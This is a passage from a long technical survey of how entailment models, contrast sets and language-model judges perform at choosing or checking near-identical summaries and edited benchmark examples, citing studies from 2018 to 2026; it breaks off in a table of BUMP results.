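Models trained on MNLI later came close to human accuracy on this task, which suggests that the training set lacked nothing essential. In *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment*, Goyal and Durrett (2020) ran three MNLI-trained models on the 373 pairs. BERT ordered 72.3% correctly, RoBERTa 78.3% and ELECTRA 82.0%, compared with 83.9% for people. RoBERTa and ELECTRA differ from BERT mainly in how they were pretrained. The error rate had halved in a year, from 35.9% to 18.0%, with MNLI as the training set throughout.

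This is strong evidence against a sweeping version of the 2021 remark. It is weaker evidence against a careful version, because the pairs are not near-copies and MNLI training is an unreliable way to get a good selector.

BERT's results varied between studies. Falke's BERT ordered 64.1% of the pairs correctly and Goyal and Durrett's 72.3%. Barrantes and Herudek (2020), in *Adversarial NLI for Factual Correctness in Text Summarisation Models*, got 71.3% and could only guess that the difference from Falke's figure lay in the implementation. Another possible reason is when training stops. Goyal and Durrett tested their ELECTRA model at many points during its MNLI training, and its accuracy on the summary pairs swung up and down while its accuracy on MNLI rose steadily. At its best on the pairs, it even beat the best version of a specialised model they had built for the task, but choosing the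 version with the highest MNLI accuracy, as is normal practice, would have missed that peak.

Goyal and Durrett conclude that general entailment is a fundamentally different problem from factuality, meaning a model can get better at one without getting better at the other. The peak also means that MNLI training can produce a very good selector, but MNLI accuracy can't be used to distinguish a good selector from a mediocre one. The dots with gaps between them in the first section illustrate the same problem.

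What, then, is missing from the gaps? Researchers have proposed several answers, and the evidence for them is uneven.

### Shared words

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that classifiers label a hypothesis as entailed whenever all its words occur in the premise. This shortcut gives the right answer when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong answer if the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge".

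MNLI does little to discourage a model from predicting entailment whenever every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. In the training set, 2,158 such hypotheses follow from the premise and only 261 do not. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model can handle them with a separate rule about negation. That leaves 128 examples out of 392,702 to teach it that word order matters.

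McCoy and colleagues tested for the shortcut with HANS, a set of examples built from sentence templates, half with entailed hypotheses and half without. Four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, were almost always right when the hypothesis was entailed. When it wasn't, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, where guessing would give 50%. BERT did better than the others on some kinds of sentence, scoring 39% when the premise joined two people with "and" and the hypothesis made one act on the other, but it scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped subject and object. On a sample of HANS, crowdworkers averaged 76% and linguists 97%. The crowdworkers' errors were spread evenly across entailed and non-entailed examples, so people were not using the shortcut.

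The cause seems to be the training data. Other tests had found that BERT can distinguish subjects from objects, but it had not learned from MNLI that the distinction matters for inference. When the researchers added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training set, an increase of about 8%, most of the models did very well on HANS, and BERT's MNLI accuracy rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%. The improvement partly carried over to sentence types they had withheld from training. In one case, however, after training on many passive premises with hypotheses that did not follow, BERT rejected every passive example in which the hypothesis did follow.

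Falke's group offered this shortcut to explain the Fraser result. It explains why the false sentence scored so high, but not why four of the five models scored it above the correct one. Every word of both sentences occurs in the source, so a model that only counted shared words would have scored them equally. The same applies to the council summaries. Thurstone's formula implies that a bias common to both candidates cannot change their order by itself.

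Overlap can still cause problems in two ways. If both scores are near 100%, the correct summary can score only slightly higher than the incorrect one. And a model that relies on shared words has not learned to check who did what. One pair that Barrantes and Herudek examined shows the second problem. In the source, a man called Saleh says that a masked militant appears in several beheading videos. The incorrect summary leaves out the militant and puts Saleh in the videos instead. A RoBERTa model strongly favoured this version.

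HANS measures whether a model assigns the correct label. It does not test whether the model would score "The actor paid the judge" higher when it is true than when it is false, or whether it could choose between two candidates. A model that gets 0% of the labels right could still rank well. McCoy's group did not test the retrained models on summaries.

### Telltale wording

MNLI has another weakness, which comes from how crowdworkers wrote its hypotheses. When asked for a sentence that was definitely incorrect, they often used "no", "never" or "nothing". For sentences that might be true, they often added a reason or a modifier such as "popular", and for definitely correct ones they replaced specifics with vague words such as "some". Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone.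 It correctly labelled 67.0% of SNLI test examples and 53.9% of those in MNLI, where always choosing the most common label would achieve about 35%. ESIM was 86.2% accurate on the MNLI test examples that this classifier labelled correctly, but only 59.3% accurate on the rest.

Ignoring the source does not explain why MNLI models choose badly. A model that did so could order the Fraser sentences correctly only by luck, and later MNLI models ordered about four pairs in five correctly. Near-copies usually differ in words such as "Monday" and "Tuesday", neither of which is a sign of contradiction, and errors caused by the words they share cancel out. The exception is an edit that inserts or removes a word the model associates with contradiction, such as "not". If the correct candidate says that the council did *not* approve the plan, the model will be biased against it.

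There is some evidence that harder training examples help. People wrote the examples in the ANLI dataset to fool a model, over three increasingly difficult rounds. *Adversarial NLI* (2019), which introduced the dataset, reports that classifiers that see only the hypothesis do poorly on ANLI but well on SNLI and MNLI. Barrantes and Herudek trained three models on MNLI and then on ANLI's 163,000 examples. With the ANLI training, scores on the 373 pairs rose from 71.3% to 75.3% for BERT (15 pairs), from 78.6% to 82.6% for RoBERTa (15 pairs) and from 79.4% to 81.0% for XLNet (6 pairs). We can't credit these gains specifically to the absence of MNLI's artifacts, because the models also got more training and different texts.

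Barrantes and Herudek examined the errors RoBERTa still made after ANLI training. In about 66% of them, the correct sentence scored more than nine tenths as high as the incorrect one, so the scores were close in most errors. In five errors, it scored less than a tenth as high, and those look like misunderstandings. We can't tell how unusual close scores were without the same figures for the pairs RoBERTa got right.

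### News and long articles

Falke's group also suggested that the classifiers had trouble because they had not been trained on news. MNLI has no newspaper genre, but a change of genre mattered little within MNLI. Williams and colleagues trained ESIM on five of its genres and found an accuracy of 72.3% on those and 72.1% on the other five. ESIM's accuracy was lowest on *Slate* magazine, the genre closest to journalism, even though its training data included *Slate*.

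The results on the 373 pairs also indicate that unfamiliar subject matter does not explain much of what went wrong in 2019. SNLI's image captions are very different from political news, yet the two classifiers trained on them came first and last. The improvement from BERT to ELECTRA required no news examples in the entailment training. Training on news might still help a model, and the 2021 selector had that advantage.

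Length matters a great deal, but only when a classifier is given whole articles. The average MNLI premise has 22 words, compared with 738 for the articles in Falke's ranking data. Mishra, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *Looking Beyond Sentence-Level Natural Language Inference for Downstream Tasks*, ran one MNLI-trained RoBERTa on both of Falke's tasks. On sentence pairs it was right 81.8% of the time. When it compared summaries with whole articles, its top-ranked summary was correct 49.5% of the time, the same as a random pick. Splitting the articles into sentences and combining the scores raised this to 66.4%.

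Laban and colleagues found the same effect on a much larger scale. They assembled six collections of human-labeled summaries and measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on consistent summaries and the accuracy on inconsistent ones. Guessing gives 50%. An MNLI model reached 56.4% when it read the whole article and the whole summary together, and 70.3% when it compared them sentence by sentence under the rule Falke's group had used. Poor results from feeding full articles into an MNLI classifier may therefore be due to length. Chen and colleagues don't say how they applied their classifier.

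Length cannot explain the errors on the 373 pairs, where every premise is a single sentence. It can explain BERT's 28.0% on the 107 articles only indirectly. The scoring rule tests each summary sentence against one article sentence at a time, so it undervalues a correct summary sentence that combines facts from two.

### Hypotheses that are never near-copies

The explanation closest to the argument about delicate boundaries is that MNLI almost never pairs the same premise with two nearly identical hypotheses that have different labels. Such pairs are very likely rare, given how the crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses. The 128 word-order examples show that even the related case, where a hypothesis closely resembles its *premise* but does not follow from it, is rare. A clean test of whether this gap does any harm would require two training sets that differ only in this respect. None of these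 studies has that, but four come close enough to be worth examining.

Mishra and colleagues wanted training data with long premises, so they converted reading-comprehension tests into entailment examples. Their largest source was RACE, which has 87,866 questions with four possible answers each. Merging a question with each answer gives four statements about the same passage that differ only in the answer. They trained RoBERTa to pick the true one. It ordered 86.6% of the 373 pairs correctly, compared with 81.8% for the version trained on MNLI, and ranked a correct summary first for 75.7% of the 107 articles.

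Mishra's group attributes the gain to the long passages. But the sentence pairs are short, and the gain there was still 18 pairs. Practice in choosing among rival statements seems to me at least as good an explanation. It doesn't fully explain the gain, because three other tests converted in the same way produced models that did worse on the pairs than MNLI's did, scoring 72.2% to 78.3%, though all three tests are much smaller than RACE. The 75.7% also looks less impressive next to Falke's original BERT, which ranked a correct summary first for 72.0% of the same articles, only four fewer.

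Goyal and Durrett's specialised model, DAE, judges the grammatical links within a sentence rather than the sentence as a whole. A parser first breaks the sentence into dependency arcs, which are links between pairs of words, such as a verb and its subject. The model estimates whether the source supports each link, then averages these estimates to score the sentence. In the false council summary, the link between "approved" and "Monday" would be the unsupported one, while nearly all the other links would be the same in both candidates.

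For training, the researchers had a paraphrasing program write ten versions of a sentence. They labelled the links in a reference paraphrase as supported. They labelled a link as unsupported if it appeared in one of the program's three least probable versions but not in the source, the reference or the program's best version. DAE ordered 83.6% of the 373 pairs correctly, against 82.0% for ELECTRA with MNLI, a lead of six pairs. The gap was larger with equal amounts of training data. A model trained on 42,000 ordinary MNLI examples got 68.8%, and one trained on links from paraphrases of MNLI sentences got 78.5%. This supports the near-copy explanation, because the second model was trained on flawed versions of correct sentences, but it also classified links instead of sentences. On 100 pairs of paraphrases, DAE and the full MNLI model tied at 79.0%.

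Goyal and Durrett also tried the most obvious way to make near-copies, exchanging words of the same grammatical type within a sentence. A model trained on such sentences judged 98.5% of links correctly in new sentences with swapped words. On the paraphrasing program's real errors it scored 71.6%, slightly below the 72.7% it would have got by calling every link supported. On sentences where a word had only been replaced with a synonym, it scored 29.6%, because it had learned to spot swaps and treated harmless changes as errors. FactCC, a checker also trained on artificially altered sentences, ordered only 70.0% of the 373 pairs correctly, fewer than RoBERTa with MNLI.

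VitaminC is a fact-checking dataset that pairs a claim with two nearly identical passages, one that supports it and one that does not, so the near-copies are premises. Laban and colleagues found that adding VitaminC to MNLI raised balanced accuracy from 56.4% to 72.1% when the model read whole texts, but only from 70.3% to 72.1% when it read them sentence by sentence. VitaminC seems to have made the model better at handling long inputs, which is puzzling, and only slightly better at judging small differences. If MNLI models mainly lacked practice with small differences, we would expect the gain to survive splitting the texts into sentences, since those differences are still there.

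These results make it plausible that close alternatives are useful training material, provided their errors resemble real ones. They don't show that a model needs such material to choose well, and ELECTRA, which had none in its MNLI training, came within seven pairs of the human score.

### Better checkers and their present standing

By 2021, entailment models could check summaries with some success. Laban and colleagues scored 74.4% across their six collections, five points better than the best earlier method, with a version that learns from the full distribution of sentence scores instead of keeping only the highest. On the collection that includes Falke's summaries, however, keeping only the highest score worked better, with 70.4% to the learned version's 64.7%. An MNLI model applied to whole texts scored 57.6% there.

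Steen, Opitz and colleagues (2023) made a further improvement in *With a Little Push, NLI Models can Robustly and Efficiently Predict Faithfulness* by subtracting the classifier's contradiction probability from its entailment probability. Many faithful texts get an entailment score near zero because the model labels them neutral, whereas nearly all the texts it labels as contradictions are unfaithful. A selector could therefore use the contradiction score to separate two candidates whose entailment scores are both close to zero. Steen's group also averaged the model's scores over 15 runs with random parts of it switched off, and trained it to disregard remarks in dialogue that need no support from a source, such as "I love pancakes".

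With all three changes, a model with 350 million parameters reached an average ROC AUC of 83.2 on TRUE, a benchmark of dialogue, summaries and paraphrases, compared with 79.8 for the unmodified model and 81.5 for another model with 11 billion parameters. Most of the gain came from dialogue. On the five summary datasets alone, the average rose from 77.7 to 79.5, still below the larger model's 82.7. ROC AUC also depends on comparisons between texts written for different sources, so a higher value doesn't guarantee better choices among candidates for the same source.

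Large language models reached the human score on Falke's pairs in 2023. In *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization*, Luo, Xie and Ananiadou (2023) gave GPT-3.5 both sentences in each pair and asked which was more consistent with the source. With no training for the task, it chose correctly for 85.2% of the pairs, five more pairs than the crowdworkers.

One article says that welfare recipients made up half of a rental company's income. When GPT-3.5 saw only a summary that left out "half of", it accepted the summary as consistent. When it also saw the correct sentence, it chose that one and pointed to the missing proportion. This is a single example, though Luo and colleagues report finding others, and it agrees with Landesberg's much larger comparison of separate and side-by-side judgments by GPT-5. When GPT-3.5 judged summaries one at a time, it often missed small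 errors. On five of six collections, it recognised over 95% of the consistent summaries but missed many of the inconsistent ones. Luo and colleagues suspect that it was relying on similarity to the article.

GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so its score doesn't show what current models can do. The 373 pairs couldn't measure that clearly either, because people agreed with the reference labels on only 83.9% of them, and some of the labels are debatable. In one pair, the "correct" sentence says that Nicolas Sarkozy's alliance has won *the* departmental elections, and the "incorrect" one says that it has won departmental elections. A model that scored 97% on this set would have learned some of the annotators' labelling habits as well as how to check a sentence against a news story.

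Evidence from 2026 therefore comes from other tasks, and it is mixed. The dedicated checker MiniCheck worked well as a selector for Wang and colleagues, while the language models in Xie and Ni's system acted on few of the planted errors. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) reports a different fault in GPT-4o-mini: when comparing pairs of summaries, it tended to judge both inadequate because they were not informative enough. GPT-3.5 had similarly given a correct one-sentence summary 1 point out of 10 for leaving out context, although three experts had given the summary full marks for consistency. This fault should matter less for two sentences that differ only in the day mentioned, since both leave out the same things.

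## Contrast sets: testing ten benchmarks with small edits

The central idea of the 2021 argument about delicate boundaries comes from Gardner and colleagues. In 2020 they took ten established benchmarks, edited test examples by hand so that the correct answer usually changed, and ran strong models on the edited versions. Scores fell on all ten benchmarks. But these scores measure whether a model answers each version correctly, while a selector only has to rank two versions correctly.

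### Habits in the test data

Researchers usually build a benchmark by collecting one large set of examples and splitting it at random into training and test sets. Both sets then reflect the habits of the people who wrote the examples, such as the telltale wording in SNLI and MNLI, so the test set will rarely expose a model that relies on them.

DROP is a benchmark whose questions about Wikipedia passages require counting, sorting or arithmetic. The most frequent answer to "How many...?" is 2, and questions about the order of events usually follow the order of the passage. Gardner and colleagues call such regularities systematic gaps because whole kinds of examples are missing.

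These are the gaps between the coloured dots in the first section, where a nearly straight line scored well although the true border was winding. A language has too many gaps to fill them all, so the paper proposes picking one test dot, called the pivot, and adding a few correctly coloured dots right next to it. If the model's line runs through this cluster in the wrong place, the model will give some of the new dots the wrong colour. Repeating this around many pivots gives a new test set.

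### Definitions

Let x be a test example and d some measure of distance between inputs. The local decision boundary around x is the set

{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}

which contains every input x′ closer to x than ε, together with its correct label y′. (This is the true boundary, which a model's own boundary may or may not match.) A contrast set is any sample from this set, usually one whose members have a different label from x. A model passes a contrast set if it gets every member right, and its contrast consistency is the share of sets it passes. The published figures count the original example as a member, so a single mistake on any version fails the whole set.

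The definition doesn't specify d, ε or how to draw the sample. Gardner and colleagues left all three to experts, who decided what counted as a small edit and which edits to make.

Contrast sets are nearly the opposite of adversarial examples, though the two are easy to confuse. To make an adversarial example, someone looks for a change that keeps the correct label the same but makes a particular model change its answer, such as a typo that switches its classification of a film review from positive to negative. The edits in a contrast set typically do change the correct label, and the experts choose them without testing them on a model. If the experts had kept only the edits that fooled BERT, BERT's low score would reflect that selection more than BERT's ability.

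### How the experts made the edits

Most of the editors had created the benchmark they were editing. One benchmark tests parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence. In "The clerics demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase "with local US commanders" modifies "talks". If the phrase is changed to "with great urgency", it modifies "demanded". The two sentences are identical up to and including "with", so a parser has to use the words that follow to get both right.

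Another benchmark, IMDb, involves classifying film reviews as positive or negative. One reviewer had been "extremely tolerant" and felt "quite sick" by the end. The edited version changed these phrases to "extremely amused" and "quite happy" and left the rest of the review as it was.

NLVR2 is the benchmark closest to a selection task. A model sees two photographs and decides whether a sentence about them is true. The experts changed either a photograph or the sentence, for example by turning two dogs into three or dogs into cats. When they changed the sentence, the photographs are like the source, and the original and changed sentences are like two candidates, only one of which is correct.

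Some edits left the label unchanged. In a benchmark on the order of events, about half of the edits changed the order in which the text mentions the events, which can leave the order in which they happened the same.

Gardner and colleagues put the average time at one to three minutes per edit for most benchmarks, so one person could make a thousand edits in roughly a week. Film reviews and parsing took much longer. Three annotators spent about 70 hours on 588 film reviews, or seven minutes per review. Each parser edit took 10 to 15 minutes because few sentences allowed a natural-sounding change and the annotator had to redo the grammatical analysis.

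### How far the scores fell

The models were at or near the best of their time, and each had been trained on its benchmark's original training data. The table shows seven of the ten benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Task | Original | Edited | Consistency | People, original → edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Counting, sorting and arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 | – |
| NLVR2 | Is the sentence true of the photographs? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 | – |
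| Quoref | Working out whom a pronoun refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 95.2 → 88.4 |
| ROPES | Applying a stated cause to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 76.0 → 73.0 |
| IMDb | Is the review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 94.3 → 93.9 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Is the argument for or against the claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 91.5 → 90.3 |
| English parsing | Where does the phrase attach? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 | – |

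(DROP and Quoref use F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. ROPES counts exact matches, and the others count correct decisions.)

Scores would also fall if the edited examples were harder. To check, researchers who had not written the edits answered at least 100 original examples from each of four benchmarks, along with one edit of each. They scored between 0.4 and 6.8 points lower on the edits than on the originals, while the models scored between 4.6 and 15.2 points lower. On IMDb and ROPES, added difficulty explains little of the models' fall. On Quoref, people lost 6.8 points and the model lost 15.1, so difficulty could account for almost half of the model's fall. Samples of about 100 are too small for differences of two or three points to mean much.

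People did not take the DROP test, where the model's score fell most. A human check was most needed there because some of the edits add a reasoning step, which makes the question harder as well as different. However, a breakdown of 100 edited questions suggests that the added steps were not the main cause of the fall. The model scored 67.5 on questions with an added step, 53.2 where the edit reversed the meaning (such as "shortest" to "longest"), and 47.3 where it changed the order of events. The original data had offered a shortcut for questions about order, and the edits removed it.

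### What consistency adds

Much of the drop from accuracy to consistency, the most striking column in the table, arises because a model must get every item in a set right. An NLVR2 set contains the original and about two edits. If a model were right on 76.4% of originals and 61.1% of edits, and its mistakes were independent, it would get about 0.764 × 0.611² = 28.5% of the sets entirely right. The actual figure is 30.1%, so consistency adds almost no information beyond the two accuracies.

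On IMDb, every set pairs an original review with an edited version that has the opposite label. The model got 6.2% of the originals and 15.8% of the edits wrong, 22.0% in total, and it failed 22.2% of the pairs. A pair with two wrong answers adds two errors but only one failure, so if such pairs were common, the failure rate would be well below 22.0%. Almost every failed pair therefore seems to have exactly one wrong answer, which means the model gave both versions the same label.

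The three figures can't all describe the same predictions on the same reviews. Failed pairs cannot outnumber wrong answers, yet here they do by 0.2 points, which is too much for rounding to explain. The appendix mentions 100 validation reviews besides the 488 test reviews, but not which originals the 93.8% covers.

A weaker form of the inference still holds. If the accuracy on edits and the consistency describe the same pairs, the model failed on the original alone in 22.2 − 15.8 = 6.4% of pairs. How many pairs had two wrong answers then depends on how often the model was actually wrong on these originals. If it was wrong on 8% of them, 1.6% of pairs had two wrong answers, and 93% of the failed pairs still had only one.

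Even this is weak evidence that models are especially likely to miss small edits. At the published error rates, if mistakes on the two versions were independent, a model would get both wrong in only about 1% of pairs. Any fairly accurate classifier that fails a pair will usually get just one of the two answers wrong.

The parser provides much better evidence, and the appendix confirms that its scores cover the same 150 originals. It got 97 originals, 69 edits and 26 complete pairs right. It therefore got exactly one version right in 97 + 69 − 2 × 26 = 114 pairs, and neither in 10. If its mistakes on the originals and edits had been unrelated, it would have got both versions right in about 45 pairs and neither in about 29. Assuming that the parser rarely chose some third word, it attached the phrase to the same word in both versions of about three quarters of the pairs, whatever came after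 the preposition. Choosing at random between the two plausible attachments would have got 25% of the pairs completely right, but the parser managed only 17.3%.

For a selector, however, giving both versions the same label may not be a mistake, because the scores can still be in the right order, as with the council summaries in the first section. The order must be right if both labels are right and wrong if both are wrong, but it could be either if only one label is wrong. The IMDb model therefore ordered at least 77.8% of its pairs correctly, and could have ordered as many as 98% correctly if few pairs had two wrong labels. By the same reasoning, the parser's preference between the two attachments moved in the right direction in at least 17% and at most 93% of its pairs. Gardner and colleagues did not report the order of the scores, so we can't tell from their results whether these models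 would have chosen badly.

### Limits of the method

If a model fails a contrast set, its decision boundary is wrong somewhere near the pivot. Most sets contain between one and five edits, so a model can pass while its boundary is still wrong at nearby points that weren't tested. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge this and add that ordinary test sets have the same limitation.

The edits also reflect their editors' interests. The parser edits cover one kind of ambiguity, in sentences that were already hard. The parser attached 79% of all prepositions correctly, but only 64.7% of those in the chosen sentences before editing. The DROP editors knew that its questions tended to follow the order of the passage, so they changed the order. This is a sensible way to look for faults, but the size of the resulting drop in score doesn't estimate how often a model goes wrong near an arbitrary example.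 The researchers warn that contrast sets made long after a benchmark's release may be biased by what existing models are known to get wrong, and they would prefer new benchmarks to be released with contrast sets.

The word "small" is used just as loosely. Changing the tolerant reviewer's opinion took two replacements. In another review, the "greatest" film becomes the "most horrendous", its rich material becomes "low budgeted", and a personal tribute becomes eleven versions of the same thing. Some edits are also clumsy. One ROPES passage ends up with tree frogs that are hard to see "when on stormy days in the plants", and a model's error there may be due to the awkward English. Many of these edits are large compared with the difference between Monday and Tuesday in the council summaries, so the drops in the table were not measured at the distances a selector of near-copies has to deal with.

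Finally, a contrast set in which every edit changes the label can't detect a model that changes its answer after any edit. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), which applies paired edits to language models used as judges, recommends testing with some edits that change the correct verdict and others that change only the surface. It also notes that the test depends on the first group really changing the correct verdict, and leaves people to decide whether they do.

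### Letting language models check or write the pairs

Human checking is slow and expensive, so benchmark builders are tempted to use a language model instead. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, measured the consequences on BLiMP, a set of English sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical respect, and on its Quebec French counterpart. A model under test gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so these benchmarks measure ranking, as a selection task does. Both include individual human judgments, about 20 for each of 348 English pairs and 12 for each of 1,693 French pairs.

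Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna checked every pair, once by choosing the more natural sentence and once by rating the sentences separately. When choosing between English sentences, they agreed with the human majority on 94% to 95% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But they caught only 9% to 20% of the pairs where most people did not support the official answer, while a single human judge caught 47%. These percentages are rough because there were only 19 such pairs in English. The pattern still makes sense, because if most official answers are right, a checker that nearly always agrees with them will look accurate and miss the bad ones.

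The good pairs that the models rejected are the bigger problem. For their main test, Tang and Qu used Gemini's separate ratings as a filter and ran ten open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on the pairs. Among pairs whose official answer most people supported, the ten models scored 18.9 points lower on those that Gemini flagged than on those it accepted. Deleting everything Gemini flagged raised their scores by 5.6 points more than deleting the same number of pairs at random. In one French pair about a painter who works in oil, acrylic and watercolour, 92% of the human judges preferred "matériaux" to "médiums" as the word for these materials. Every checking method flagged the pair, and eight of the ten models got it wrong.

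The models also scored 13.7 points lower on pairs that a single human judge flagged, so some of this is ordinary difficulty. A repeat on Dutch sentences, with the method fixed in advance, found a gap of 13.4 points and a smaller gain from filtering, 1.6 points. The damage is also limited, because the ranking of the ten models hardly changed, and filtering by people raised average scores just as much on the English and Dutch pairs. The language-model filter left scores higher only on the French pairs, by 3.4 points. Tang and Qu suggest that the checkers and the tested models share preferences because they were trained on similar text, but their data can't confirm this.

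Language-model judges also rejected correct edits in *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026), which used two of them to check 529 edits that crowdworkers had made to restaurant reviews. The judges rejected 84% of the edits that failed to make the intended change, but also half of the correct ones, partly for awkward wording or for changes of meaning that the human labels did not cover.

Tests also become easier when a language model writes the edits. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (2025), Gill, Ravichander and Marasović had GPT-4 Turbo write new questions and edits for DROP and for CondaQA, a benchmark about negation. Sixteen researchers in the field compared the generated material with human-written material and often preferred the generated version, which followed the guidelines more closely. But the generated material was easier for models. On DROP questions with an added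 reasoning step, o3-mini's consistency rose from 60% with human-written edits to 76% with generated ones, and GPT-4o's rose from 34% to 60%. On CondaQA the ranking of models changed too. Llama 3.3 had the highest consistency of five models on the human-written sets and the lowest on the generated ones. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024) similarly found that models often did better on contrast sets written by GPT-4o than on the original test examples.

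### Newer models on contrast sets

The edited film reviews soon stopped being difficult for models. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 19 models, and the best scored 95.7% on these reviews. They also tested Flan-T5, an 11-billion-parameter model, on most of the text-only contrast sets. It had already been trained on data from the original benchmarks. Its consistency was far above the 2020 figures on IMDb, Quoref, ROPES and a benchmark of common sense about time, but there was no clear gain on DROP. Asking the model to reason step by step before answering did not raise its consistency on any benchmark.

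Results on DROP had improved by 2025, though not by much. Gill and colleagues report an F1 of 84.3 on the originals and a consistency of 53.5% for o3-mini, compared with 79.9 and 39.0% for the 2020 model. Llama 3.3's consistency was only 35.5%. The comparison probably understates progress. The 2020 model was trained on DROP and had learned the form its answers take, and an answer with an F1 of 0.8 or less counts as wrong, so a newer model can fail a set by phrasing a correct answer differently.

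CondaQA has scores for people on whole sets, which the 2020 study lacked. Each set combines one question with four versions of a passage: the original, a paraphrase, a version that changes what the negation applies to, and one without the negation. People answered 91.9% of the original questions correctly and got 81.6% of the sets entirely right. The figures were 72.4% and 45.9% for o3-mini, and 78.8% and 48.5% for Llama 3.3. Because even people score ten points lower when every version has to be right, 100% is not a suitable baseline for consistency. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) reports 46.8% accuracy and 2.2% consistency for BERT-large, the kind of model that Gardner and colleagues tested.

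Newer tests apply the same principle to models from 2026, and the results depend heavily on the kind of edit. Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 logic questions with four reformulations each for *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly but got all five versions right for only 60.3% of them. GPT-5.4 got all five right for 86.6%, and the reasoning model o4-mini for 96.9%.

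The old weakness explains little of GPT-5.4-mini's 60.3%. The model lost most of its points on double negatives and on statements turned into their logical equivalents, where it changed its answer even though the correct answer stayed the same. Only one of the four reformulations reverses the correct answer, for example by changing "Is the ground wet?" to "Is the ground not wet?". GPT-5.4-mini got both the base question and this reversal right 94.6% of the time, compared with 98.6% for GPT-5.4 and 99.1% for o4-mini. When GPT-5.4-mini was allowed to reason at length, its score for complete sets rose to 85.4%.

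In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) report much worse results. They inserted "not" or a similar expression into open questions, as in "What is *not* the capital of Spain?", and counted how often a model that had answered the plain question correctly repeated that answer. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%. The questions are peculiar, since almost any city would correctly answer the one about Spain, and a helpful reader might take the "not" for a slip, although the researchers checked that the negated questions were grammatical and unambiguous. The results therefore don't contradict the near-perfect scores on yes-or-no reversals, but they show that inserting one word can still fail to change a model's answer.

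The six open models in the study repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident in it. Yoon and colleagues examined the internal representations of four of them and found that "not" shifts the representation in much the same direction whatever the question. The shift weakens the retrieval of "Madrid" and promotes some favoured alternative, such as "Paris". If the support for "Madrid" is strong enough, the shift is too weak to overturn it. This is an example of the slope problem from the first section, since the output has to change a lot in response to one word but changes too little.

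Models can also answer questions about an image based on what is usual rather than what the image shows. *CDH-Bench* (2026) pairs images of ordinary scenes with images that violate common sense, and asks questions about both. On yes-or-no questions, GPT-5.4 was right 93.3% of the time for the ordinary images and 63.7% for the odd ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better on the odd images (90.3%) than on the ordinary ones (87.7%), so not all recent models have this weakness.

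## Summaries with one planted error: ranking a pair versus judging a single text

Gardner and colleagues did not report how models ranked the two versions of an example, but Ma, Cao and colleagues (2022) measured this directly in *BUMP*. They collected 889 pairs of news summaries that differ by one error planted by a person, and ran twelve automatic measures on both versions. The measure that ordered the most pairs correctly was a poor detector of unfaithful summaries in general.

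### How people planted the errors

The originals are reference summaries from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. For Task 1, the researchers asked crowdworkers to write seven versions of the summary for each of 100 articles, each with a minimal edit that introduced a prescribed type of error. The instructions explain the error types using an article about the first Ebola vaccine, which the FDA approved in 2019.

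A predicate error changes what happened. Having the FDA "produce" the vaccine is an intrinsic error, because the article discusses production, while having it "reject" the vaccine is extrinsic. An entity error changes who or what was involved, such as by making the vaccine one for COVID-19 (which the article mentions) or SARS (which it doesn't). A circumstance error changes the time, duration or place. The seventh type, a coreference error, is a pronoun or other reference that points to the wrong thing or to nothing.

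The researchers checked every edit and relabelled the 16% that had the wrong error type. For example, one worker who was asked to insert a circumstance error changed the value of a drugs haul from $105 million to $250 million. The article gives 250 as the haul's weight in kilograms, so the researchers relabelled the edit as an intrinsic entity error.

For Task 2, other workers edited summaries of 100 more articles and could plant any single error they liked. All but five of these errors fitted the existing types.

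| Error | Task 1, intrinsic | Task 1, extrinsic | Task 2, intrinsic | Task 2, extrinsic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicate | 116 | 76 | 17 | 28 |
| Entity | 128 | 115 | 28 | 62 |
| Circumstance | 82 | 78 | 22 | 33 |

(Task 1 also has 98 coreference errors, and Task 2 has one.)

Some of the free edits were subtle. One summary said that thieves had entered a building through its "communal" elevator shaft, and a Task 2 worker changed "communal" to "private", which is wrong only because the article says that several businesses use the elevator. Four of the twelve measures scored the original summary higher than the edited one, compared with nine when a Task 1 worker changed the shaft to a staircase. Eight of the twelve measures ordered a larger share of pairs correctly in Task 2 than in Task 1, although Ma and colleagues conclude that Task 2 is harder.

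### Good at ordering, poor at detecting

Ordering accuracy is the share of pairs in which the original gets the higher score, and a tie counts as a failure. ROC AUC is the chance that a randomly drawn original outscores a randomly drawn edited summary, usually one about a different article. These are the results for eight of the measures on Task 1, in per cent:

| Measure | Ordering accuracy | ROC AUC | Ordering, intrinsic errors | Ordering, extrinsic errors |
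|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 91.9 | 60.1 | 92.3 | 93.3 |
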